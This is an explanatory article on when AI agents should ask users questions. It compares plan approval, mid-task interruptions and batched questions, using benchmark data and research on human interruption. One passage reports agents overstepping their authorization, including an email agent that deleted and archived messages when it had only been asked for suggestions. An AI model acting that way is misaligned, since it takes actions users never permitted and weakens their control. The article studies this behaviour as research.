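# When an AI agent should ask: approving a plan first, interrupting mid-task, or batching questions

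## Three ways for an agent to ask

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It reads files, runs commands, queries databases or sends messages, then uses the results to pick its next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps, until it judges the task finished. The sequence of actions from start to finish is the agent's trajectory. These actions change things outside the conversation. An agent that misreads a request at its third action may base the next thirty on that misreading, whereas a reader can discard a chatbot's bad answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns that an agent's mistakes can spread and compound.

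People rarely write complete instructions. An agent that finds a gap can guess, search for the answer itself, or ask someone. If it asks, it can present its whole plan for approval before starting, stop at the unclear step, or save up its questions and ask them together.

### What an instruction leaves out

A task is underspecified when its instructions leave out something the agent needs to do it as intended. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made such tasks from ones that agents could already do at least in part. They used a language model to pick out the separate pieces of information in each prompt, deleted one or two, and ran agents on what remained. They labelled the gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if results differed from run to run, and benign if the agents still reached the right result.

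On one of their three benchmarks, a set of general tool-use tasks, five models solved an average of 96% of the tasks at least once in three attempts when given complete information. When information was missing, they solved 44%, or 73% if they could question a simulated user. On office tasks, the simulated user raised the figure only from 30% to 37%. The models, which include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are several generations old, so the exact percentages matter less than the study's classification of missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reused that classification in an experiment on the timing of answers.

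The sorting has four kinds, which Pu and colleagues drew from agents' failures on 33 office tasks:

| Kind | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." For whom, and how long? |
| Constraint | The rules, limits or methods to follow | "Book a reasonable flight." On what budget? |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." Which one, and where is it? |
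| Context | Background the writer took for granted | "Send the report to the team." Which team, and by email or chat? |

Other benchmarks use different categories. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) plants missing, ambiguous and contradictory information in its tasks, and any of these could concern a goal or an input.

A vague detail can also hurt an agent's performance more than a missing one. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", one model solved 19% of the office tasks, compared with 30% when they deleted the detail. Their explanation is that a deletion can leave a noticeable gap, whereas a vague phrase encourages the model to guess confidently.

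An agent doesn't need to ask about everything a request leaves out. It can often find the name of an input file by listing the folder, but it can't look up what the user wants to name a file that doesn't exist yet. Some omissions become apparent only after the agent has started work. *JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) uses tasks where the request contains enough for the agent to begin, but a decision that belongs to the user becomes concrete only after the agent has inspected the materials or produced a draft.

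### The customer-records example

Suppose a small firm tells an agent to move its current customers to a new database and tidy up the old one. The agent needs about 40 actions to read the exported data, set up tables, convert fields, import the data, check it, and clear out the old database. The instruction leaves three things unspecified.

- Which customers count as current? Somebody who ordered last month surely does. Somebody who last bought four years ago but still pays for a service contract may or may not. This is a goal gap, because it settles what the finished database should contain. (The border with constraints is not sharp: Pu and colleagues would file a filter such as "only active" under constraint.)
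- Which of two export files is the latest? One has the later file date, the other contains the later orders. This is an input gap.
- May the agent delete the old records? The firm may have a rule about how long it keeps them, which makes this a constraint gap. The agent also needs somebody's permission.

### Asking what is wanted, asking for permission

A clarifying question asks for missing information about what the person wants, such as which export file to use. A permission prompt asks the person to allow or refuse one specific action, such as a command that deletes 1,200 rows. According to the documentation for Anthropic's agent-building toolkit, these are the two situations in which Claude requests input from a user. Both requests go through the same function in the developer's application, and the agent stops until that function returns a response. The response to a clarifying question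 is a chosen option or free text, while the response to a permission prompt is "allow" or "deny", possibly with changes to the command.

The deletion step in the example raises both. Suppose the agent asks whether the firm still needs its records of former customers, and the owner replies, "No, not since we closed the second shop." The agent has learned a fact about the firm, but the owner hasn't told it to delete anything and may not realise that the same table holds old invoices.

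In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built this separation into software that sits between a customer-service agent and its tools. When a cancellation lacks a reason, the software asks the customer for one and adds that the answer "supplies context only". It then displays the exact cancellation and its consequences, such as a refund. Only the typed word CONFIRM authorises the cancellation, and each confirmation authorises one execution.

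A user's approval of a permission prompt is weak evidence that the agent has understood what they want. An owner who approves a command to delete 1,200 rows may not know that the agent counted people with service contracts as former customers.

Agents sometimes overstep, doing more than the user authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a woman who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages, though she loses nothing important. The researchers turned 44 documented cases of overstepping into 286 test tasks and ran four recent models on them under various settings. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. That figure counts only oversteps the researchers had specified in advance, so it may miss others.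 The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, since an agent that is able to delete files doesn't necessarily have permission to. A simulated user would answer clarifying questions, but the answers never widened what the agent was allowed to do.

### The three patterns

In **plan approval**, the agent states what it intends to do and waits for approval before it changes anything. It may read freely beforehand. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls this "plan preview" and distinguishes it from "step confirmation", a checkpoint before a single action that is irreversible, ambiguous or unusual. Some products have a setting for plan approval, such as plan mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

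With the customer records, the agent might spend its first eight actions reading the two exports and the old database. It then writes a plan to import everyone who ordered in the past two years, take the data from the file with the later orders, and delete the remaining old records. The owner adds the people with service contracts, strikes out the deletion, and approves it. The agent then carries out the revised plan without stopping. It has asked no clarifying questions, but it stated its guesses in the plan, where the owner could correct them or let them stand.

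A **mid-task question** interrupts work that the agent has already begun. *HiL-Bench* describes the skill behind it as recognising, partway through, that neither exploration nor inference will supply the missing information. In *JarvisBench*, for example, a second program decides when to interrupt the working agent. It watches the agent, pauses it between two actions, asks the user one focused question, cancels the action that was about to run and passes the answer back. The work already done stays in place.

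Here the agent starts on the customer records at once. At action 4 it finds two export files and stops to ask which to use. The owner answers, and the agent sets up tables and converts fields until about action 15, when it has to filter the list and stops to ask who counts as a current customer. By action 36 it has imported and checked everything, and only the old records remain. It asks whether the firm has to keep them. If the answer is no, it then asks for permission to delete them. The owner gets one question at a time, whenever the agent needs an answer to continue.

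**Batched questions** are questions that the agent saves up and asks all at once, either before the work or during it. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests coding agents on building software for a client whose requirements are incomplete, uses something close to batching before the work. In its standard procedure, the agent inspects the materials, questions the client until it decides it has enough information, and then writes the program with no further contact. The client answers questions but has no plan to approve.

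*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models questions that stay pending until the person gets to them. Meanwhile, the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Because the agent doesn't have to stop at its first doubt, it has time to collect several. Small batches are already a standard feature of Anthropic's toolkit, which lets Claude put up to four multiple-choice questions in one request.

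For the customer records, the agent notes the problem of the two files at action 4 and keeps working. It sets up the new tables and writes the import script, which is the same whichever file is right. Around action 12, all the remaining work depends on the owner's answers, so the agent sends one message asking which file to use, who counts as current and what should happen to the old records. The owner answers all three questions together and the agent finishes the task, though it may still show a permission prompt before deleting anything if the owner's answer did not clearly order the deletion.

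An agent can also combine these patterns, for example by sending a batch of questions, turning the answers into a plan and submitting the plan for approval. Anthropic notes that clarifying questions are especially common in plan mode, while Claude is still exploring the code.

### What asking costs, and what not asking costs

When an answer comes too late or never, the agent may have to redo its work. Gulati and colleagues describe an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. In the customer-records job, an agent that discovered at action 35 that it had imported the wrong file would lose most of its work. A wrong deletion could be worse, because without a backup the records can't be recovered.

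A question from an agent interrupts the person who has to answer it, which takes time and can cause errors and strain. Pu and colleagues showed that agents can be prompted to interrupt less, but that their work gets worse. In 300 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model asked 266 questions when the user was described as waiting in a live session to help, and 124 when the user was described as a busy executive. The benefit of having a user to ask fell from 25.6 points to 16.7 on their measure of partial progress. The user was simulated, so the experiment measured how asking less affected the agent's work, but not how interruptions affect a person.

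Waiting is a separate drawback, because its length depends on when the person is free and hardly at all on how hard the question is. The owner needs only ten seconds to choose between two files, but if they are out until the evening, an agent that stopped at action 4 loses the day, though it can use some of that time if it has independent work left.

The last problem is that people may approve requests without paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The company takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but Anthropic was arguing for a mode with fewer prompts, and it grants that most of the commands were probably safe. If so, a careful reader would have approved nearly all of them too. Paying attention also doesn't prevent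 every error, because a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch mistakes in the details of a low-level command, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. For example, the owner may carefully read and agree to "delete records of customers inactive since 2020", but the command that the agent later runs may contain the wrong year.

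## How the value of an answer changes as the work proceeds

### What an answer is worth

An answer has value to an agent only if it could change what the agent does. The decision theorist Ronald Howard expressed this idea mathematically in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. He imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal an unknown fact to someone about to make a decision, and asked how much that person should pay to hear it. The value of the information is the expected outcome of deciding with the answer, minus the expected outcome of the best choice without it.

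Suppose the agent in the customer-records job has two export files and thinks there is a 60% chance that the one with the later orders is right. Importing the wrong file would mean an hour of rework. If the agent picks the likelier file, it has a 40% chance of losing 60 minutes, which is an expected loss of 24 minutes. If the owner tells it which file is right, the expected loss is zero, so the answer is worth 24 minutes. The agent should ask if the question would take up less than 24 minutes of the owner's time.

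The answer is worth less to an agent that is already fairly sure. If the chance of a wrong guess were 5%, the answer would save only three minutes on average, so a question that takes ten minutes would not be worth asking. An unreliable answer is also worth less. In the original case, if the owner mixes up the files one time in ten, an expected loss of 6 minutes remains after asking, and the value of the answer falls from 24 minutes to 18.

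A perfect decision-maker can always ignore an answer, so free information never leaves them worse off on average. If agents in an experiment do worse after a late answer than after no answer, then either they handled the answer badly or the difference is noise.

### Commitment

Howard's clairvoyant speaks before the decision. An agent makes one small decision after another, and an answer may arrive when it has already acted on many of them. Gulati and colleagues describe this with a quantity they call commitment. C(t) is the share of the actions taken up to time t that depend on the missing information, so it lies between 0 and 1. They propose a ceiling on what a late answer can be worth:

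value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

If half of the agent's actions so far rest on a guess about the missing detail, the answer is worth at most half what it would have been at the start. It may be worth less, because the agent also has to reconcile the answer with what it has already done.

The shape of C(t) should depend on what information is missing. A goal affects nearly every action, so Gulati and colleagues expected commitment to rise steeply at the beginning and the value of an answer to fall just as fast. They expected the same for missing context. For a missing input, they predicted a gradual decline, because the input matters only to the steps that use the data and the agent may find it by exploring. The agent may not notice a constraint until it breaks it, and they thought a late answer about a constraint might cause enough rework to cancel part of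 the answer's benefit.

The ceiling helps illustrate how an answer's value changes, but it is a poor way to measure that value. Because C(t) is a share of the work done *so far*, it can equal 1 after a single action, and the formula then makes the answer worthless even though starting again would mean losing only one action. The formula also treats committed actions as permanent, but an agent can often rewrite a file or drop a table it has just made. Gulati and colleagues measured how often agents succeeded and compared the shape of those results with their predictions, but they didn't measure C(t) for each kind of gap.

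### Supplying the missing detail at five points

The experiment used 84 of the incomplete tasks that Pu and colleagues had made by deleting details. Thirty-six came from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, 30 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair real code. Each task ran under seven conditions. In one, the agent had the complete instruction, and in another, it had only the incomplete instruction throughout. In the other five, it started with the incomplete instruction and received the missing detail 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent could not ask questions, so the design separates the effect of an answer's timing from the agent's skill at noticing that it needs one.

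GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 did only those from MCP-Atlas. Three attempts at each condition made 6,048 runs in total.

The measure of success is pass@3, which counts a case (one task given to one model) as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeds. This is generous, because a user normally lets an agent try once. An agent that succeeded at random on a third of its attempts would score about 0.70.

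The percentages are shares of the average number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. On MCP-Atlas that average was between 6 and 20, so "10% of the run" nearly always means "after the first action".

| Benchmark | Missing | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instruction | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 18 |
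| MCP-Atlas | Input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 28 |
| MCP-Atlas | Constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 23 |
| MCP-Atlas | Context | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 5 |
| TheAgentCompany | Goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 65 |
| TheAgentCompany | Input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 50 |
| TheAgentCompany | Constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 15 |
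| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 24 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 31 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Context | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 12 |

The top row shows the steepest fall. Agents on MCP-Atlas that learned the goal after about one action did almost as well as agents that had known it all along. When they learned it 30% of the way through, their score dropped from 0.78 to 0.50, and by 70% the answer made no difference. One of these tasks asked for data in a format suited to spreadsheets, but without further guidance the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. An early message fixed this immediately. By the halfway point, two of the three models had built their processing around JSON and had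 to discard three to five actions.

Still, the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is a fall from 14 solved cases to 9, out of 18.

### Do goal answers really expire sooner than input answers?

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, while an answer about an input keeps its value until about 50%. The goal row roughly fits that description, although an answer at 30% still gave 0.50, compared with 0.40 with no answer.

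The input row doesn't fit the pattern. On MCP-Atlas, an input answer given at 10% raised the score from 0.33 to 0.46, but one given at 30% or 50% raised it only to 0.36. An input answer at 30% therefore kept 23% of its early benefit, compared with 26% for a goal answer. The input curve looks flatter mainly because it started lower and had less room to fall.

Their significance tests support the same conclusion. An answer reliably beat no answer only for outcome-critical goal and constraint gaps, where the agent fails without the missing detail, and the latest point at which it did so was 30% of the way through the task. For input gaps, they found no reliable benefit at any of the five points.

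It is still plausible that agents can work around a missing input for longer than a missing goal. In one task, agents asked to query "the customer database" without being told which table to use listed the tables, looked at the columns and eventually found the right one. But this reasoning and 28 cases don't establish a window that closes at 50%.

### Is a late answer worse than none?

According to the abstract, any kind of answer that arrives after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The clearest support is the MCP-Atlas input row, where the score was 0.25 with an answer 90% of the way through and 0.33 with no answer. That gap is about two tasks out of 28.

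The rest of the table mostly does not show this pattern. Of its 22 scores for answers that arrived at 70% or 90%, twelve are above the score for no answer, four equal it and six are below it. On SWE-Bench Pro, every late answer beat no answer. Answers at 90% scored 0.71 for a goal, 0.75 for an input and 0.68 for a constraint, compared with 0.46, 0.63 and 0.56 for no answer. Gulati and colleagues summarize their data better elsewhere in the paper than in the abstract, describing the benefit as declining continuously, with no sharp cutoff after which an answer becomes useless.

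The SWE-Bench Pro results have their own problems, though. Some of the repairs took a single action, so all five timings were the same and a "90%" answer came after the first action. The researchers kept these tasks in, which flattens the curves and makes late answers look better than they are. Several scores are also higher than the score for complete instructions, such as 1.00 against 0.83 for input. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to small samples and to a separate message standing out more than the same words inside a long prompt. The four SWE-Bench Pro rows also add up to 88 cases, but 18 tasks and three models make only 54 pairs. The researchers say each pair belongs to one row, so the surplus is unexplained. On MCP-Atlas, the rows cover only 74 of 144 possible pairs because the researchers dropped any pair with a failed condition.

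The TheAgentCompany results can't show how the timing of an answer affects its value. Even with complete instructions, the models solved at most 29% of the cases in any row, and none of those with a missing constraint, so better timing could not have helped much. The MCP-Atlas constraint row is uninformative for a similar reason, because the score was 0.12 both with complete instructions and with no answer.

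### How much work a late answer wastes

An agent can recover from a late answer and still have wasted work, so success rates don't capture the full effect of the delay. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions an agent took before the answer arrived that didn't appear in the run with complete instructions. On TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions rose from 0% when the answer arrived at the 10% point to 9.6% at 30% and 21.7% at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. For SWE-Bench Pro, they report the number of such actions, which rose from 0.7 to 10.4.

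These figures overstate the waste. An agent that lists a database's tables before it finds the right one has learned something, but its searches count as wasted if a fully informed agent would have skipped them. The benchmarks probably differ because office tasks tend to start with steps that are useful whatever the answer is, such as opening a browser, while the first action in a short tool-use task may already depend on the answer.

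Wasted actions are also weaker evidence of commitment than they seem. On MCP-Atlas, 38% of the actions before the 10% mark were ones an informed agent would not have taken. An answer about the goal still kept about 95% of its value at that point, though it should have lost a large part if those actions had been irrecoverable. The agents started again, which takes little work after one action.

Gulati and colleagues also argue that the timing effects depend on the task rather than the model. They ranked the task variants by success for each model and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and from 0.34 to 0.67 across all benchmarks. But the rankings would also agree if the models merely found the same tasks hard, so the correlation is little evidence about timing.

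### When the models asked of their own accord

In a separate study, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions and recorded when they used it. Each model ran 100 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany that were missing a detail, which a simulated user supplied if asked.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Questions in total | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
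|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | none | not given |

When GPT-5.2 asked questions, it asked 1.7 on average and sometimes as many as five, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never asked more than one. In the prompt, the models were warned that the task might lack critical information and told to use the tool to get it, but Gemini 3 Flash did not use it in any of the 100 sessions.

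The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but the label is odd because every task had something missing and the model asked in only half of the sessions. The paper suggests that Claude's higher success may reflect better questions. Claude may equally be better at office work, and the paper acknowledges that it can't distinguish the two explanations.

They also conclude that no model asked within the best window for any kind of gap, but by their own figures, GPT-5.2's average of 43% falls inside the window for inputs. The window for goals comes mostly from MCP-Atlas, while the sessions took place on TheAgentCompany, where the timing of a goal answer made no measurable difference. The models did rarely ask near the start, and 72% of first questions came between a quarter and half of the way through. How much this delay hurt their results on these tasks is unknown.

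### Other experiments and newer models

The models in the experiment date from late 2025. The nearest thing to an independent replication comes from Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, who used 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. An agent began with a flawed or incomplete request, and a message from the user then supplied something it needed. The researchers varied the moment of that message and recorded the percentage of tasks completed:

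| Model | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 56 | 55 | 57 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 44 | 41 | 42 | 13 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 28 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 24 | 9 |

All four models did far better with a message at 80% than with no message. Three did somewhat worse when the message came late, which fits the idea of commitment, but the strongest, Opus, did better. Zou and colleagues infer that large models can reuse their earlier progress, while smaller ones are hindered by it. Part of their evidence is unusable, because the later figures for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, are identical to those for DeepSeek. The contrast between Opus and the others remains, though it rests on one model.

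In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start from a museum called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent overlooked the old starting point, which was still in the website's form, and reported times for the wrong route. This earlier commitment was easy to undo, since correcting the form would have taken a couple of actions.

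An agent can become committed to an approach even without acting. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted corrections into models' written reasoning while they solved mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy generally fell as the corrections came later, by up to 60%, although the models had done nothing outside their own reasoning that needed undoing. When the correction came 30% of the way through, in about 80% of the resulting errors the model doubted the correction and continued with the original problem. Wu and colleagues then added a short note, phrased as the model's own thought, that the user had verified the change. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder tests. With the note, one model's accuracy on programming stayed level regardless of when the correction came. Some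 of the decline therefore comes from how models treat late messages, and better training or prompting might remove that part.

Conversations show a similar pattern. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested models in conversations that revealed a task piece by piece. Models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. The suspected cause is that an early attempt contains assumptions that later clash with what the user says. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation with a test on arithmetic problems, in which deleting the model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages restored part of the lost performance.

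For newer models the best evidence is in *SWE-Clar*, from October 2026. In an additional test, two models could keep asking after they had started to write the program, which the standard procedure forbids:

| Model | No questions | Questions before and during coding | Questions before coding only | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

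The figures are the share of 100 programs that passed every test. Agents that finished their questions first did much better than those that asked along the way, which still did better than those that didn't ask. A separate quiz showed that the agents that could ask throughout also understood the requirements less well at the end. One explanation in the paper is that they confused assumptions they had since dropped with what the client currently wanted.

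The comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the agents chose their own questions and may have asked about different things in the two conditions. An agent that knows it can ask later may also prepare less carefully. Still, the result is good evidence that the 2025 models had not eliminated the problem. It also fits how people work. In the real client conversations behind the benchmark, 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up within the first quarter of the conversation.

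### Putting a price on waiting

These experiments measure what an answer does for the agent's work and charge nothing for the question. To decide when to ask, an agent also has to count the interruption. A simple formula for the expected cost of settling a question at time t is

cost(t) = (1 − q(t)) × K + p × C(t) × R

Here q(t) is the chance that the agent has found the answer itself by time t, K is the interruption cost, p is the chance that its interim guess was wrong, and R is the cost of redoing everything. Waiting lowers the left-hand term because the agent may no longer need to ask, but raises the right-hand term because more work depends on the guess.

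For the customer-records job, take K = 10 minutes, p = 0.4 and R = 60 minutes. These numbers, and the values of q and C below, are made up for illustration.

| When the agent asks | Which export file? (input) | Who counts as current? (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 |
| A quarter of the way through | 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 60 = 7.4 | 10 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 60 = 29.2 |
| Never | 0.4 × 60 = 24 | 0.4 × 60 = 24 |

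For the export file, waiting is better than asking at the start. After a quarter of the job, the agent has a 50% chance of having worked out the right file (q = 0.5), and little of its work depends on the choice (C = 0.1). Waiting saves the owner an average of five minutes of interruption and risks 2.4 minutes of rework. Asking at the start would be better if an interruption took less than 4.8 minutes of the owner's time.

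The agent can't find out by searching whom the owner regards as a current customer, so q stays at zero and waiting gains nothing. Meanwhile, most of the work comes to depend on the agent's guess (C = 0.8). The answer was worth 24 minutes at the start, but by the commitment formula it is now worth at most 24 × 0.2 = 4.8 minutes. The question takes ten minutes, so asking at this point is worse than never asking.

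That last result depends heavily on how the formula treats R. A quarter of the way through an hour's job, the agent has done only about 15 minutes of work. If a wrong guess meant repeating only the affected part of those 15 minutes, the time lost by asking late would be 10 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 15 = 14.8 minutes, well below 24. The figure of 29.2 applies only if the early mistake would already take nearly as long to fix as the whole job, perhaps because the agent has loaded the wrong customers into a live system and other programs have copied them. In a draft that nobody else uses, a late question about the goal is usually still worth asking.

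The "never" row also slightly overstates the time lost by not asking, because it assumes that a wrong guess comes to light only at the end. For the input question, an agent that searched for the right file during the first quarter, and carried on with its guess if it found nothing, would lose 13.2 minutes on average. Asking at that point would still reduce the average loss to 7.4 minutes.

The chance of having found an answer rises more slowly with each search. In the mathematical model behind *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, the agent doesn't know whether the answer is in the records, and every failed search makes that less likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is there and that, if it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that the agent has found it is then 30% after one search, 45% after two and 52.5% after three, and can never exceed 60%. The chance that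 the next search succeeds falls from 30% at the outset to 8% after three failures. Searching a few times before asking can be sensible, but searching ten times rarely is, because commitment may keep growing after the chance of success has almost gone.

An agent should search longer before asking when sending a question costs more. With those same probabilities and a delay cost of 1 per period, an agent with no other work should ask immediately if sending the question costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8. Other work can change the decision, since an agent with something useful to do loses less time while it waits for a reply. In the paper's example, an agent buying supplies doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. If it still has prices to calculate, it should ask the manager at once and calculate them while it waits. If it has nothing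 else to do, it should look through old orders first.

The question about deleting the old customer records follows a different curve from the other two. Nothing depends on the answer until the agent runs the deletion command near the end of the job, so C stays at zero until then, and asking at any earlier point takes ten minutes. Once the command runs, C is 1, and rework can't restore the records without a backup.

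## What an interruption costs the person who answers

In the customer-records example, each question took ten minutes of the owner's time, but that figure was made up. The owner was probably doing something else when the question arrived, so a measured figure would have to include the time needed to get back to that work, as well as the time spent reading the question and replying. Researchers were studying interruptions long before language models existed, mostly by interrupting volunteers during a laboratory task and recording their speed, accuracy and mood.

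### From the alert back to the work

Suppose the owner is entering supplier invoices when the agent finds the two export files and asks which one to use. An alert appears, and the owner finishes typing a line before opening it. *Interruption Management and Recovery in Time-critical Supervisory-level Tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Donmez, 2013) calls the time between an alert and the person turning to it the interruption lag.

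The owner then has to remember what the agent is working on, and perhaps open both files. Choosing between them takes ten seconds. When the owner returns to the invoices, they have to work out which supplier came next and whether the last entry included the tax. The time this takes is called the resumption lag.

An interruption can cause errors that remain after the owner has resumed work. The owner may skip an invoice or enter one twice and not notice until the end of the quarter. *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) quotes an office worker who lost track this way: "I forget what I was testing and I might retest the same thing."

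The consequences of an interruption can be severe. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit who were working through their preflight checklist when air traffic control called with new taxiing instructions and a wind warning. After the call, the crew did not return to the checklist. They took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

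### Why it is hard to pick up where you left off

Altmann and Trafton (2002) argued in *Memory for goals* that goals have no special storage and that people forget them as they forget other things. Older theories often treated a person's goals as a stack, where a new goal goes on top and the previous one is still intact when the new one is finished. These theories imply that an interruption should have no lasting effect.

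In their model, every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does. Old goals fade gradually, so they keep competing with the current one. The interference level is the expected activation of the strongest competing goal. If the goal of finishing the invoices is above that level, the owner will probably recall it, but activation fluctuates, so the owner sometimes recalls a competing goal instead.

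A new goal has to be strengthened above the interference level, which takes time. If it is strengthened too much, it later competes with the next goal. An owner who has thought hard about customer files may still be thinking about them after returning to the invoices.

While the person answers, the suspended goal becomes less active in memory, and the person needs a cue to retrieve it. The cue has to be present both when the person sets the goal aside, so that the two become linked, and when the person returns to it. A half-entered invoice line can be this cue if the person notices it before the agent's question covers it.

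Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that forces the player to keep suspending one goal to achieve a smaller one. A simulation based on the model matched the timing and errors of human players. *Interrupting Problem Solving* explains that, under the model, a goal's activation falls as a power function of the time since the person last thought of it. If the exponent were one half, for example, activation would halve between the first minute and the fourth, then take until the sixteenth to halve again, so most of the forgetting would happen early.

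Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that unexpected interruptions made players of a similar puzzle, the Tower of London, slower to retrieve their goal. Longer interruptions slowed them further, as expected, but so did more complex ones, which suggests that forgetting over time is only part of the problem. If a question requires the owner to compare two files for five minutes, it takes longer to answer than a ten-second choice and also makes the invoices harder to resume.

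The model also explains why a little warning helps. In the experiments that Sasangohar and colleagues review, people have a shorter resumption lag when they can prepare during the interruption lag, or when a place marker, such as the cursor, is still where they left it. A dialog box that fills the screen without notice removes both aids.

### Better and worse moments

A breakpoint is a moment between two parts of a person's task. An interruption should do less harm at a breakpoint because the person has just finished one part and has less unfinished work to remember.

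Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested this with three computer tasks: correcting a document, summarising a short news film, and finding a professor's publication on the web. First, 25 people watched recordings of the tasks and noted where one step ended and the next began. The researchers treated the boundaries that most viewers agreed on as the best moments to interrupt, and points in the middle of a poorly defined step as the worst. In the document task, for example, the best moment was just after a correction and the worst was during one.

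Sixteen people then did the tasks while an experimenter watched their screens remotely. At a best, worst or random moment, the experimenter filled the screen with a news paragraph, and the participant had to pick a headline for it. Some trials had no interruption. After every trial, participants rated their experience on scales from 0 to 5.

Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, frustration 49% and time pressure 55%. Participants also judged the program 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. (The paper's introduction presents the 56% as a *reduction* from worst to best, but a rise of 56% corresponds to a reduction of 36%.)

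A designer who can't detect breakpoints will interrupt at random moments, so the comparison between the best moments and random ones matters more in practice. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but with 16 participants that difference was not statistically reliable. Time pressure was the only rating that differed reliably between the two.

Timing had no measurable effect on how long people took to do the task, or on the resumption lag. The lag measure was crude, however, because the software logged only when the participant brought the task window back to the front, to the nearest second, and a person can look at a window for some time before remembering what to do in it. Later experiments did find effects on performance. Sasangohar and colleagues cite 2006 work by Bailey and others in which interruptions at boundaries between tasks did less harm to completion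 times, error rates and mood.

### Faster work, more stress

People who are interrupted may keep up their output by trying harder. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager and answer three sets of 12 emails. They answered one set without interruption. During the other two, someone playing their supervisor phoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes, asking about personnel in one set and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

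| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, without the interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
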